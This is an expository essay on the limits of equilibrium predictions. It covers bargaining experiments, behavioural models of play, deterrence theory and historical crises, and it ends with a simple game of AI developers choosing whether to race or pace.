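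Where equilibrium predictions succeed, people face the same simple choice many times and quickly learn how it went. They mostly want money or, in sport, goals. In sport, one side's gain is also the other's loss, so fairness hardly matters. The successful predictions are also about totals, prices and frequencies rather than individual choices. If penalty takers play the equilibrium perfectly, nobody can correctly predict the direction of the next shot much more than 60 per cent of the time. A pay dispute or a treaty negotiation has almost none of these features.

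### Bargaining over real money

In the ultimatum game, the full version of Weibull's example, the proposer can suggest any split of the money, and a refusal still leaves both players with nothing. If both cared only about money, the proposer would make the smallest possible offer and the responder would accept it. Werner Güth and colleagues published the first experiment in 1982. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues later combined the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

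The proposers may be more selfish than they look. If half of responders would refuse 20 out of 100, offering 20 earns the proposer 40 on average. If nearly all would accept 40, offering it earns almost 60. When experimenters remove the responder's right to refuse, proposers give away much less, though many still give something. Of Weibull's five assumptions, the one that most clearly fails is that responders prefer a small share to nothing. An analyst who measured responders' actual preferences beforehand could include them in the payoffs and forecast reasonable offers using ordinary equilibrium analysis.

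Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared three games in which equilibrium gives one side nearly everything. With experience, play approached the equilibrium in two but not in the ultimatum game. In one of those two, nine buyers made competing offers to a single seller, and the price soon rose until the seller took almost the whole gain. A buyer who thinks this unfair can't prevent it, because another buyer will pay, whereas a responder in an ultimatum game can punish an unfair offer alone by rejecting it. The same people might therefore look selfish in a market and vengeful in a negotiation, which is close to what Gintis told Green.

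Timing is another problem for equilibrium models of bargaining. In the best-known model, published by Rubinstein in 1982, two players take turns making offers, and the value of a deal is multiplied each round by a factor δ, which is less than 1. The first proposer asks for a share of 1/(1 + δ), or about 53 per cent when δ is 0.9. The other accepts at once, because both can see that delay would only waste money.

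Bargainers often wait until just before a deadline to agree. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker gave pairs about ten minutes to divide a prize. A large share of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, many of them in the last five, and some pairs ran out of time. Changing the prizes and what the bargainers knew about them affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. Silence a week before a strike deadline is therefore weak evidence that talks will fail. But waiting is risky when a message can arrive late or someone can misjudge the last offer.

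Information that a standard bargaining model treats as irrelevant can also affect the terms. Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets, which gave each person a chance at their own prize. When each person knew only their own prize, pairs tended to split the tickets equally. When both knew that one prize was larger, they shifted tickets towards the person with the smaller prize, to make the expected winnings more equal.

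### The same facts read from two sides

In Fearon's model, bargaining can fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, 1995) showed that it can also fail when both sides have read the same documents. Green's remark that role-players read evidence in their own favour is based on this research.

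Pairs of students read a case file, based on a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost them both money. If they failed, the driver had to pay what a real judge had already decided to award after reading the same file.

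Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who read the file first. Both groups knew their roles by the time they guessed and negotiated, so the difference came from how they had read the evidence. The motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by about $18,500 on average among pairs who knew their roles before reading, and by about $7,000 among those who learned them afterwards.

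To see why that matters, let J_P and J_D be the awards that the plaintiff and the defendant expect, and c_P and c_D the costs each would pay to go to court. The plaintiff will take anything above J_P − c_P, and the defendant will pay anything up to J_D + c_D. A deal that suits both exists only if

J_P − J_D ≤ c_P + c_D.

If both sides expect the same result in court, there is always room for a settlement, as in Fearon's model. If their expectations differ by $18,500, there is room only if going to court would cost them at least that much combined. Both sides have the same information here, so a model with a common prior rules out differing expectations as an explanation for failed settlements. Gartzke's argument about predicting wars depends on leaders' errors cancelling out, but self-serving errors don't cancel out, because each side makes them in its own favour.

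The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked teachers' union leaders and school board presidents in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to theirs. The union leaders named districts with slightly higher salaries than the board presidents did, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. The nurses who compared themselves with junior doctors were in a similar position.

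At least one remedy is easy to apply. When Babcock's group had the students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the share who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4. Telling them about the bias did much less, because they tended to assume it applied to the other side. A mediator can use this result without predicting what a given pair will agree on.

### Contests between models of human play

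To measure how well equilibrium does across games in general, Roth and colleagues randomly generated 40 two-player games in which one player's better odds were always the other's worse odds. Pairs played one game 500 times against the same opponent. The researchers then calculated how many pairs you would have to watch before their average behaviour predicted a new pair as well as a given theory did. They call this the theory's equivalent number of observations:

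S²/(M − S²),

where M is the theory's mean squared error and S² is the variance in behaviour between people playing the same game. For equilibrium in the first 100 rounds, M was 0.0750 and S² was 0.0320, which gives about 0.74. You would do better to watch one pair.

| Model | First 100 rounds | Last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.4 | 12.7 |
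| Normalised fictitious play | 7.1 | 107.1 |

In the reinforcement model, players drift towards options that have paid well. In the fictitious play model, they also consider what the other option would have paid. Equilibrium predictions improved as players gained practice, as Nash's mass-action interpretation would suggest, but after 400 rounds they were still less accurate than predictions based on watching two pairs play. Players' interests in these games are strictly opposed, as in a penalty kick, so opposed interests alone don't explain why footballers play so close to equilibrium.

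Most of the other contests concern the first time people play a game, which is closer to a one-off dispute. Wright and Leyton-Brown collected 142 games from ten studies, with nearly 14,000 choices. In 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to a choice that at least one person made. So that one such choice would not rule equilibrium out, they assumed that each player sometimes chooses at random. Equilibrium still predicted worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten studies. Quantal level-k predicted best overall. It combines limited steps of reasoning with errors that are less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff.

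Fudenberg and Liang set an easier task, predicting only the most common choice in games with three options. Fudenberg and Liang (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used 86 games from earlier experiments:

| Method | Most common choice predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33 |
| Nash equilibrium | 42 |
| Level-1 | 72 |
| Decision tree trained on features of the games | 77 |

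They then looked at the nine games that the decision tree got right and level-1 got wrong. In one, an option that paid 43, 91 or 11, depending on the other player's choice, had a higher average than one that paid 47, 51 or 28. But 51 per cent of people chose the second, safer option, and only 30 per cent chose the first. Adding one parameter for risk aversion to the level-1 model fixed such cases, and the new version was right in 89 per cent of a new set of games with random payoffs.

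Equilibrium did better when Fudenberg and Liang generated 200 more games designed to defeat that model. In these games, a good rule for predicting play was to pick the equilibrium that was best for both players, if there was one. The most accurate method predicted which of the two rules would work in a given game, then applied it. People seem to play an equilibrium when it is also obviously attractive.

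The largest of these studies, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 93,000 choices from 4,900 people across 2,416 games with two options per player. It used a neural network as a benchmark, scoring each theory by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing it achieved. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent, even though every game had an equilibrium in which nobody randomised. Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion scored 82 per cent.

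Allowing the amount of noise to vary from game to game closed most of the remaining gap. With two steps of reasoning and variable noise, the score was 96 per cent. In games that an index rated as more complex, people took longer to choose and their choices followed expected payoffs less closely. A forecaster therefore needs to consider how hard a situation is to think through, which the definition of equilibrium does not include.

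In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether a language model could apply what researchers know about human play to unfamiliar games. They started from a game in which two people each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for, with a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. They wrote instructions telling GPT-4o to reason different numbers of steps ahead, and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices. Then they defined 883,320 variants of the game, drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each.

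On average, the simulated players gave the choices people actually made 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model did, but only 1.22 times as much as a forecast that treated every option as equally likely. The equal-odds forecast must therefore have beaten both theories. This scoring penalises confident mistakes, and more than half of the equilibrium forecasts named a single option, apart from an allowance for 20 per cent random play. Many games also had several equilibria, and one had 10,051, so Manning and Horton had to use Harsanyi and Selten's criteria to choose among them.

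The result for the cognitive hierarchy model may be too harsh. Manning and Horton set the average number of reasoning steps at 1.5, following the model's inventors, because they had no data from the new games. Wright and Leyton-Brown had estimated it at 0.51 to 0.59. The lower figure implies that about 58 per cent of people choose at random, rather than 22, and would have made the model's predicted probabilities less extreme.

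### Experienced leaders and high stakes

Students playing for a few dollars, or volunteers pretending to be rival AI developers, arguably have little in common with a foreign minister, who has months to prepare, a staff to check the reasoning and a great deal to lose. Crawford is sceptical that these conditions lead to equilibrium reasoning, and writes that he has not found even anecdotal evidence of it among poker experts or financial quants.

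Knowing game theory doesn't seem to make people much more likely to play the equilibrium either. Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve asked members of the Game Theory Society, from which Green also recruited, to play the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100 and a penalty of 2. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, 3 chose the equilibrium claim of 2 and 33 chose 95 or more. They presumably knew the equilibrium but expected their colleagues to ignore it, and against those colleagues a claim of 2 would have been a bad choice.

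In experiments, higher stakes have made people more willing to accept low offers but have barely improved their reasoning. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in poor villages in north-east India, with sums worth up to about 1,600 hours of work. At the highest stakes, almost nobody refused an offer, even when it was a small share of the total. Twenty per cent of such a large sum is still a lot of money, so this is what you would expect if people value both money and fairness. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for avoiding common errors of judgement. The students took about 40 per cent longer to answer but were hardly more accurate.

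The experimental evidence closest to diplomacy goes against the equilibrium prediction. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy or policy strategy, play the ultimatum game. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to refuse low offers, and those with more experience made higher demands. The leaders may have learned that a reputation for refusing bad deals is useful, and kept refusing them in a game where that reputation didn't help. If so, refusing low offers was a mistake in the experiment, but a forecaster should still expect it in real talks.

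Skill gained in one setting may not transfer to another. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that Spanish professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in a card game with the same structure as a penalty. Levitt, John List and David Reiley found no such transfer among the professionals they tested, including poker players and footballers, and Wooders found departures from equilibrium when he reanalysed the Spanish data. Even if the first result holds, the Spanish footballers had spent years practising essentially the same contest. Heads of government rarely face more than one or two crises that could lead to war, and rarely face the same opponent under the same conditions twice.

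## What the history of deterrence shows

Governments have relied on strategic reasoning in deterrence more than in almost any other area. Since the 1950s, nuclear states have built their forces on the assumption that an opponent will weigh losses against gains and hold back. Researchers still disagree about how often this works, partly because a completely successful threat leaves little to observe.

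### When a threat should work

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a cost that outweighs its gain. Suppose a state, the challenger, would gain G from an attack. The defender has threatened a response that would cost the challenger C, and the challenger thinks the defender will carry it out with probability p. The challenger holds back when

pC > G.

If the challenger would gain 20 by acting and a response would take 100 away, the threat works as long as the challenger thinks a response is more than 20 per cent likely.

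In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) state the condition more carefully. The challenger compares attacking with leaving things as they are, using its own estimates of every quantity. If V is the value of leaving things as they are, the challenger holds back when G − pC < V. The simple version sets V at zero. A threat that would work in that case can fail against a challenger whose position is bad and getting worse. If V is −30, for example, the same threat works only if p is above 50 per cent.

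This predicts the direction of change. Other things equal, attacks become less likely as the threatened response becomes more severe or more probable. A point prediction, or a forecast of whether threats could deter an AI project, would need the challenger's own values for all four quantities.

Nuclear weapons make C enormous, but they also make the threat ruinous to carry out. An American president who destroyed Moscow over Berlin would have expected to lose American cities. So p should be close to zero, by the same reasoning that dismissed the nurses' threat to refuse a low offer. The game of chicken has a similar problem, because both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium. Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, points out that chicken can explain the long peace between the superpowers only if leaders are rational when an opponent deters them and irrational when they threaten mutual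 destruction.

Thomas Schelling offered two ways around this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state can give up its freedom to back down, for instance by stationing troops where any attack would kill them and make it very hard for their government to stay out. Or it can make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, taking steps that raise the risk of a nuclear war starting through accident, panic or a local commander's decision, rather than threatening to start one on purpose.

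Suppose a state would lose 50 by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Suppose also that one more escalation would either make its opponent yield or start a war. Escalating is then worthwhile if the risk of war is below 5 per cent. An opponent that would lose only 30 by backing down should accept a risk of no more than 3 per cent. The side with more at stake can therefore push further, and the crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk. But neither side knows the other's limit, and the threat works only if the risk is real, so two governments can both act rationally and still end up in a nuclear war.

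### Counting successes and failures

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a rival from seriously considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a specific challenge. General deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis erupts (Beardsley and Wilkenfeld 2024). Most of the statistical work covers extended immediate deterrence, where a defender tries to stop a threatened attack on a third country.

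In an early study of 17 such cases, Bruce Russett found that deterrence failed in 11. Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984) covers 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. In a revised set of 58 cases, deterrence succeeded in 34, or 59 per cent.

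*Testing Deterrence Theory* (Huth and Russett, 1990) reports that its statistical models correctly classified 78 per cent of the original cases and 84 per cent of the revised ones. Guessing "success" for every revised case would have been right 59 per cent of the time. The models clearly captured some pattern, but they were classifying the same cases used to fit them, which is much easier than forecasting new ones.

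Lebow and Stein recoded the cases and accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters, and at most two of those as successes. In most of the cases they discarded, they saw too little evidence that the challenger had seriously meant to attack or that the defender had seriously meant to resist. They argued that governments move troops for many reasons, so researchers have to infer intentions from documents and context. Huth and Russett replied that documents don't exist for many of the cases, and that a researcher who judges intentions without fixed rules may be influenced by knowing how the crisis ended.

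Findings about deterrence depend heavily on how researchers code individual crises. Huth and Russett count the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who wrote an influential set of case studies, count it as a failure. Of three studies that considered the 1958 crisis over the island of Quemoy, one coded it as a success, one coded it as a failure, and one left it out as not serious enough.

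*Practicing Coercion* analyzes the same data differently, testing which conditions were necessary or sufficient for deterrence to succeed. On that test, Lebow and Stein's coding supports deterrence theory more strongly than the coding by the theory's defenders does.

### The threats nobody challenges

In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) argues that the two teams' results differ as one would expect if states choose which crises to enter. Such choices can distort the historical record.

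Suppose 200 states each want to seize something from a neighbour, and each would lose 100 in a war. Half of the neighbours have a firm promise of protection from a great power, so their challengers put p, the probability that it will fight, at 80 per cent. The other half have a vague promise, so their challengers put p at 20 per cent. In each group, the challengers' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A state starts a crisis only if it would attack given its current estimate of p. The great power then mobilises, which raises p to 90 per cent where the promise was firm and 70 per cent where it was vague.

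| | Firm promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Never start a crisis | 80 | 20 |
| Start a crisis, then back down | 10 | 50 |
| Attack | 10 | 30 |
| Success rate in crises | 50% | 63% |
| Success rate overall | 90% | 70% |

Deterrence prevented 160 of the 200 attacks, and firm promises worked much better than vague ones. A historian who studied only the 100 crises would conclude that deterrence works 60 per cent of the time and that vague promises work better. Firm promises look worse in the crises because they had already put off everyone except the most determined challengers.

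In Fearon's version, leaders also lose political support at home if they make a threat and then back down, so opportunists avoid crises where they expect resistance. Lebow and Stein discarded cases in which the threats looked weak, which would have left them with the crises that had the most determined challengers. The theory predicts that deterrence will often fail against such challengers, so the low success rate they found doesn't show that credible threats are useless.

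Fearon illustrates this with July 1914. Austria expected Serbia to fight, so it believed Serbia's mobilisation but learned nothing new from it. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as to back down, and Britain even less likely to intervene. Britain's warning on 29 July could therefore change German expectations more, and Bethmann cabled Vienna twice urging restraint. By then Austria was too committed to reverse course quickly.

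Germany expected no American resistance in a dispute over Venezuelan debts that ended in 1903. It accepted arbitration when the United States concentrated its fleet in the Caribbean, although it had little reason to think Theodore Roosevelt would go to war.

These cases fit the argument, but Fearon chose them as illustrations. The argument also makes a low success rate in crises weak evidence against deterrence, because either strong general deterrence or threats that hardly matter could produce it. Studying peaceful pairs of states as well would help, but many of them never wanted to fight, which dilutes the evidence. In an example from Achen and Snidal, if an alliance seems to cut the probability of war by 10 per cent in a sample where half the pairs have no quarrel, it must cut the probability by 20 per cent in the other half. Researchers seldom know what share of pairs have a quarrel.

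Later tests have not settled the matter. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett studied 97 deterrence encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984 and found considerable support for hypotheses from deterrence theory. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that increases in many of the theory's variables can help deterrence succeed at some levels and hurt it at others. This makes even the direction of change in a crisis hard to predict. The simple condition gives the direction when everything else stays the same, but a change in military strength or interests can also alter who starts a crisis and how the other side responds.

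### Do more nuclear weapons win crises?

In Schelling's contest of risk, a larger arsenal might help a state by making war less terrible for it. If superiority cut the loss from a nuclear war from 1,000 to 800 in the earlier example, the highest risk the state would accept would rise from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) makes an argument of this kind and reports that, in data on 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises, the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win.

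*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines more than 200 compellent threats (military threats meant to make a state do something, such as give up territory) made from 1918 to 2001, and finds that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things and that the drawbacks of using them as punishment are too great, but they accept that the weapons may still deter attacks. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* notes Schelling's related suggestion that compelling is harder than deterring because the state making the demand has to move first.

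Both findings could be true, because Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare having nuclear weapons with not having them. A larger arsenal might help a state in a crisis with another nuclear state, even if having nuclear weapons doesn't make a state's demands more effective in general.

But the mechanism behind Kroenig's result is doubtful. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Charles Glaser objected that even the smaller arsenal could cause the stronger state's society to collapse, which would cancel any advantage in numbers. In the arithmetic above, the advantage disappears if both sides regard nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, whatever the death toll. Glaser also thought that in many crises between nuclear powers nobody considers using the weapons.

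Selection effects are a problem here too. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies don't deal with these effects adequately. For example, if weaker states quietly concede easy issues to nuclear states, the open threats on record will mostly concern demands the target was always going to resist.

### Four crises

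In early September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies predicted that it wouldn't, because the risk would be out of line with its past behaviour. But Nikita Khrushchev had approved the deployment months earlier, and missiles were already arriving. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later argued that no method could be expected to foresee when an opponent was about to make a dramatic mistake. If so, forecasts that assume a rational opponent fail in the cases a government most needs to know about.

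After American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade rather than ordering the air strikes and subsequent invasion that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended. According to Theodore Sorensen, an adviser, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. He did not know that Cuba held about 42,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate, or that they had around 100 tactical nuclear weapons, some of them meant for use against an invasion. American participants in the crisis learned of those weapons' role only at a conference in Havana in 1992.

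On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered the torpedo made ready before Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer aboard, helped calm things down. Other accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's approval.

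The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. This ending fits Schelling's theory, since both leaders drew back as the risk grew. But neither could measure that risk, and much of it came from decisions by people they didn't control.

It is also hard to say whether deterrence worked in the Cuban missile crisis. The American warning failed to stop the Soviet deployment, but Khrushchev had already made his decision when the warning came. Lebow and Stein point out that one Soviet aim was to deter an American invasion of Cuba, and no invasion came. Huth and Russett left the crisis out because they counted only attempts to deter the use of military force.

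**The Middle East, 1973.** Israel had beaten Egypt badly in 1967 and still had the stronger air force. Israeli military intelligence so expected Egypt to wait for bombers or missiles that could offset Israel's air advantage before going to war, and it rated war unlikely until the day before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The analysts were broadly right about Egypt's chances in an all-out war, but President Anwar Sadat was planning a limited one. Egyptian forces would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, to force diplomacy to restart.

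Egypt had lost the Sinai peninsula, and talks about its return had stalled. In the earlier condition, V was very low, but the analysts had been thinking mainly about p and C. Egypt did badly in the later stages of the war, but a 1979 peace treaty provided for the return of Sinai. A rational model can fit all of this once it includes Sadat's aims, which Israel's analysts had got wrong.

Argentina's military government invaded the British-ruled Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, expecting Britain to protest and then negotiate. It had some reason to expect this, because Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area, and the islands are about 8,000 miles from London. The British government had expected Argentina to apply diplomatic and economic pressure before using force. Britain sent a naval task force and retook the islands in June. About 650 Argentine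 and 255 British servicemen died.

So p was too low in this case. The junta also faced an economic crisis, and crowds were protesting in Buenos Aires days before the invasion. Achen and Snidal quote Lebow's suggestion, from his study of the war, that policymakers "are probably inordinately influenced by immediate and predictable costs". A government that may fall next month gives little weight to a defeat that might come in three months. Once the fleet had sailed, backing down would also have hurt the junta more politically than it would have before the invasion.

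On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. Over the next few days the two sides attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit Pakistani air bases, including one near Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

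*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes two views of how nuclear weapons affect conflict. One is that they make states more cautious about using any military force against each other. The other, the stability-instability paradox, is that nuclear threats have less influence on smaller conflicts because they are hard to believe. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 counts against a strong form of the first view. India had raided across the line of control in Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan proper in 2019, and it went further in 2025, even though Pakistan has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

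The paradox fits better, but it would also have fitted a smaller exchange or none, so no one could have used it to predict where the fighting would stop. Each side could also conclude from a four-day war that it had shown resolve and the other had backed down, which would make the next crisis more dangerous.

### What the SIGMA games foresaw

In early 1964, the Johnson administration was considering whether bombing North Vietnam would save South Vietnam. Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, argued that the North would call off the war because it feared losing its new industry, becoming dependent on China and facing further escalation. He was applying the deterrence condition to an opponent that was already fighting.

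The Pentagon tested the idea by having officials act it out in war games. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) dates the first of that year's games to 6–9 April, with three teams of about 15 players. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) describes how it worked. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, one played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South), and one played China. The teams submitted their military and political moves, and a group of experts decided what happened next.

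According to Harold Ford, who took part for the CIA and later wrote the agency's history of its advice on Vietnam, North Vietnam did not give in to the bombing in the game and instead sent more troops south. The American team then had to either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention or back away and lose credibility. In September the Pentagon ran SIGMA II, whose players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, General Curtis LeMay. Bombing again failed to bring victory closer.

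In the SIGMA II wargame, US Marines landed in South Vietnam on 26 February 1965. The actual landing was on 8 March. According to the Hoover Institution, the games anticipated a commitment of more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the director of a 1964 game, who thought the North could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" that the South could then deliver by air and commando raids.

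An intelligence panel gave a reason later that year. North Vietnam's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and spread across largely self-sufficient villages, so losing its factories would not change most people's lives much. Its leaders also expected American will to weaken. Rostow had valued the factories roughly as an American planner might.

In October 1964, after both games, an official intelligence estimate predicted that the North would probably respond to gradually increasing air attacks by temporarily suspending its own attacks. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected more attacks, which is what soon happened. The games had therefore predicted the North's response better than the official estimate did. Green likewise found that role-playing predicted better than unaided forecasts.

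The near match on the landing date was probably luck. People remember SIGMA, a series of ten games, because its gloomiest findings came true. The two games of 1964 may not have been fully independent, since the defence official John McNaughton seems to have played on the North Vietnamese side in both. Even so, players of different ranks reached the same broad result five months apart, while many of their colleagues still expected bombing to work.

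The game results had very little effect. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown they were ineffective, and apparently got no answer. LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as biased or useless. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the findings got past McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson, who led a State Department study of the bombing idea that year, had a different explanation. Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Johnson had been assured that senior officials read the study, but they felt they had no alternative because they would not accept a negotiated settlement likely to bring a communist takeover.

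At the Hoover Institution's event, the historian Mark Moyar blamed the bombing policy partly on Schelling's theory, which had persuaded McNamara and others that a measured amount of force would send a clear signal. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit much harder from the start. The SIGMA results are evidence against gradual bombing, but weaker evidence about a sudden, massive campaign. They also fit the deterrence condition quite well if C is the harm from the bombing as the North itself judged it. The theory could not supply that number, but people told to think like the North's leaders came much closer to it.

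### The argument of 1989

By the late 1980s, several scholars had concluded from crises like these that rational deterrence theory had failed. Achen and Snidal disagreed in the journal *World Politics*. They argued that case studies are useless as tests of the theory because they concentrate on crises, where general deterrence has already broken down. They valued the case studies as history and as a source of ideas, but thought the critics had no comparably powerful theory to offer instead.

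Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, replied that deterrence theories can't predict anything from rationality alone. The theories generally also assume that a challenger is willing to take risks for gain, is free of domestic constraints and can tell whether it is the challenger or the defender. Lebow and Stein thought the evidence contradicted these assumptions. Sadat and the Argentine junta, for example, were arguably trying more to escape a bad situation than to seize an opportunity. Lebow went on to argue that the theory is too flawed for refinements to save it.

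Jervis's *Rational Deterrence* takes a more moderate position. It argues that many of the case studies contradict older versions of deterrence theory but are compatible with some rational theory. Others don't fit any rational theory, because leaders' policies are often inconsistent or worse than the available alternatives. Even when leaders are rational, the theory doesn't specify their values and beliefs, so only empirical research can identify them.

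Achen and Snidal were divided over whether leaders actually calculate expected gains and losses. They thought the answer didn't matter as long as leaders behave as if they calculate, much as an athlete can play well without solving equations. Jervis answered that leaders deal with far more complicated situations than athletes, face far fewer of them and rarely get clear feedback. The laboratory and sports evidence supports Jervis on this point.

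Achen and Snidal are right that a collection of cases where deterrence failed can't show how often it fails, but their case is weaker as a defence of forecasting. They quote the game theorist Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" doesn't exist, and concede that nobody had yet worked out a fully satisfactory version of the underlying game. They defend the theory's main conclusions, such as that a more credible threat deters better. That claim can be true even if the theory can't usefully forecast the outcome of a particular crisis.

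### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people often cite this as the best evidence for deterrence. The record does make a high annual risk of nuclear war unlikely. If the probability had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 0.95⁸¹, or less than 2 per cent.

The record is much less informative about smaller risks:

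| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

Someone who began by thinking that an annual chance of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent was as likely as one of 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by about two to one. That is a modest shift for such a long record. The difference between the two figures matters because the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century is about 10 per cent at the lower figure and 63 per cent at the higher.

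A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic, because much of the danger probably came in a few crises. If there had been ten confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis, each with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the world would have had a 60 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. The record may also be biased, since a large enough nuclear war would have left few people to study it.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war don't show what prevented it, because three different explanations predict the same outcome. Leaders may have feared retaliation, as deterrence theory supposes. They may have come to believe that using nuclear weapons would be morally wrong. John Mueller has argued that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant, because the memory of two world wars and general satisfaction with the post-war order would have kept the great powers at peace anyway.

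Evidence from individual crises helps a little in judging whether nuclear weapons deter attacks. Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and this fear affected what they did. But Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which certainly had them. Neither attacker seems to have expected nuclear retaliation over disputed land, and neither suffered it.

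## What models of AI races assume and predict

AI race models are formal games in which companies or states building advanced AI choose between speed and safety. They can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, which means holding capability back so that safety work can keep up. In this kind of race, a developer might cause a disaster that harms itself and its rivals without anyone retaliating. Deterrence, when it works, depends instead on an attacker expecting the other side to strike back.

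### A small race

Two developers each choose once whether to race or pace. Each one that races adds d to the probability of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The payoffs are illustrative, with developer 1's first:

| | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 paces** | 3, 3 | 1 − d, 5(1 − d) |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5(1 − d), 1 − d | 2(1 − 2d), 2(1 − 2d) |

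The next table gives one developer's payoff from each choice at three values of d.

| d | Rival paces: race or pace | Rival races: race or pace | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 or 3 | 0.8 or 0.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 | 3.25 or 3 | 0.6 or 0.65 | Chicken |
| 0.45 | 2.75 or 3 | 0.2 or 0.55 | Pacing is dominant |

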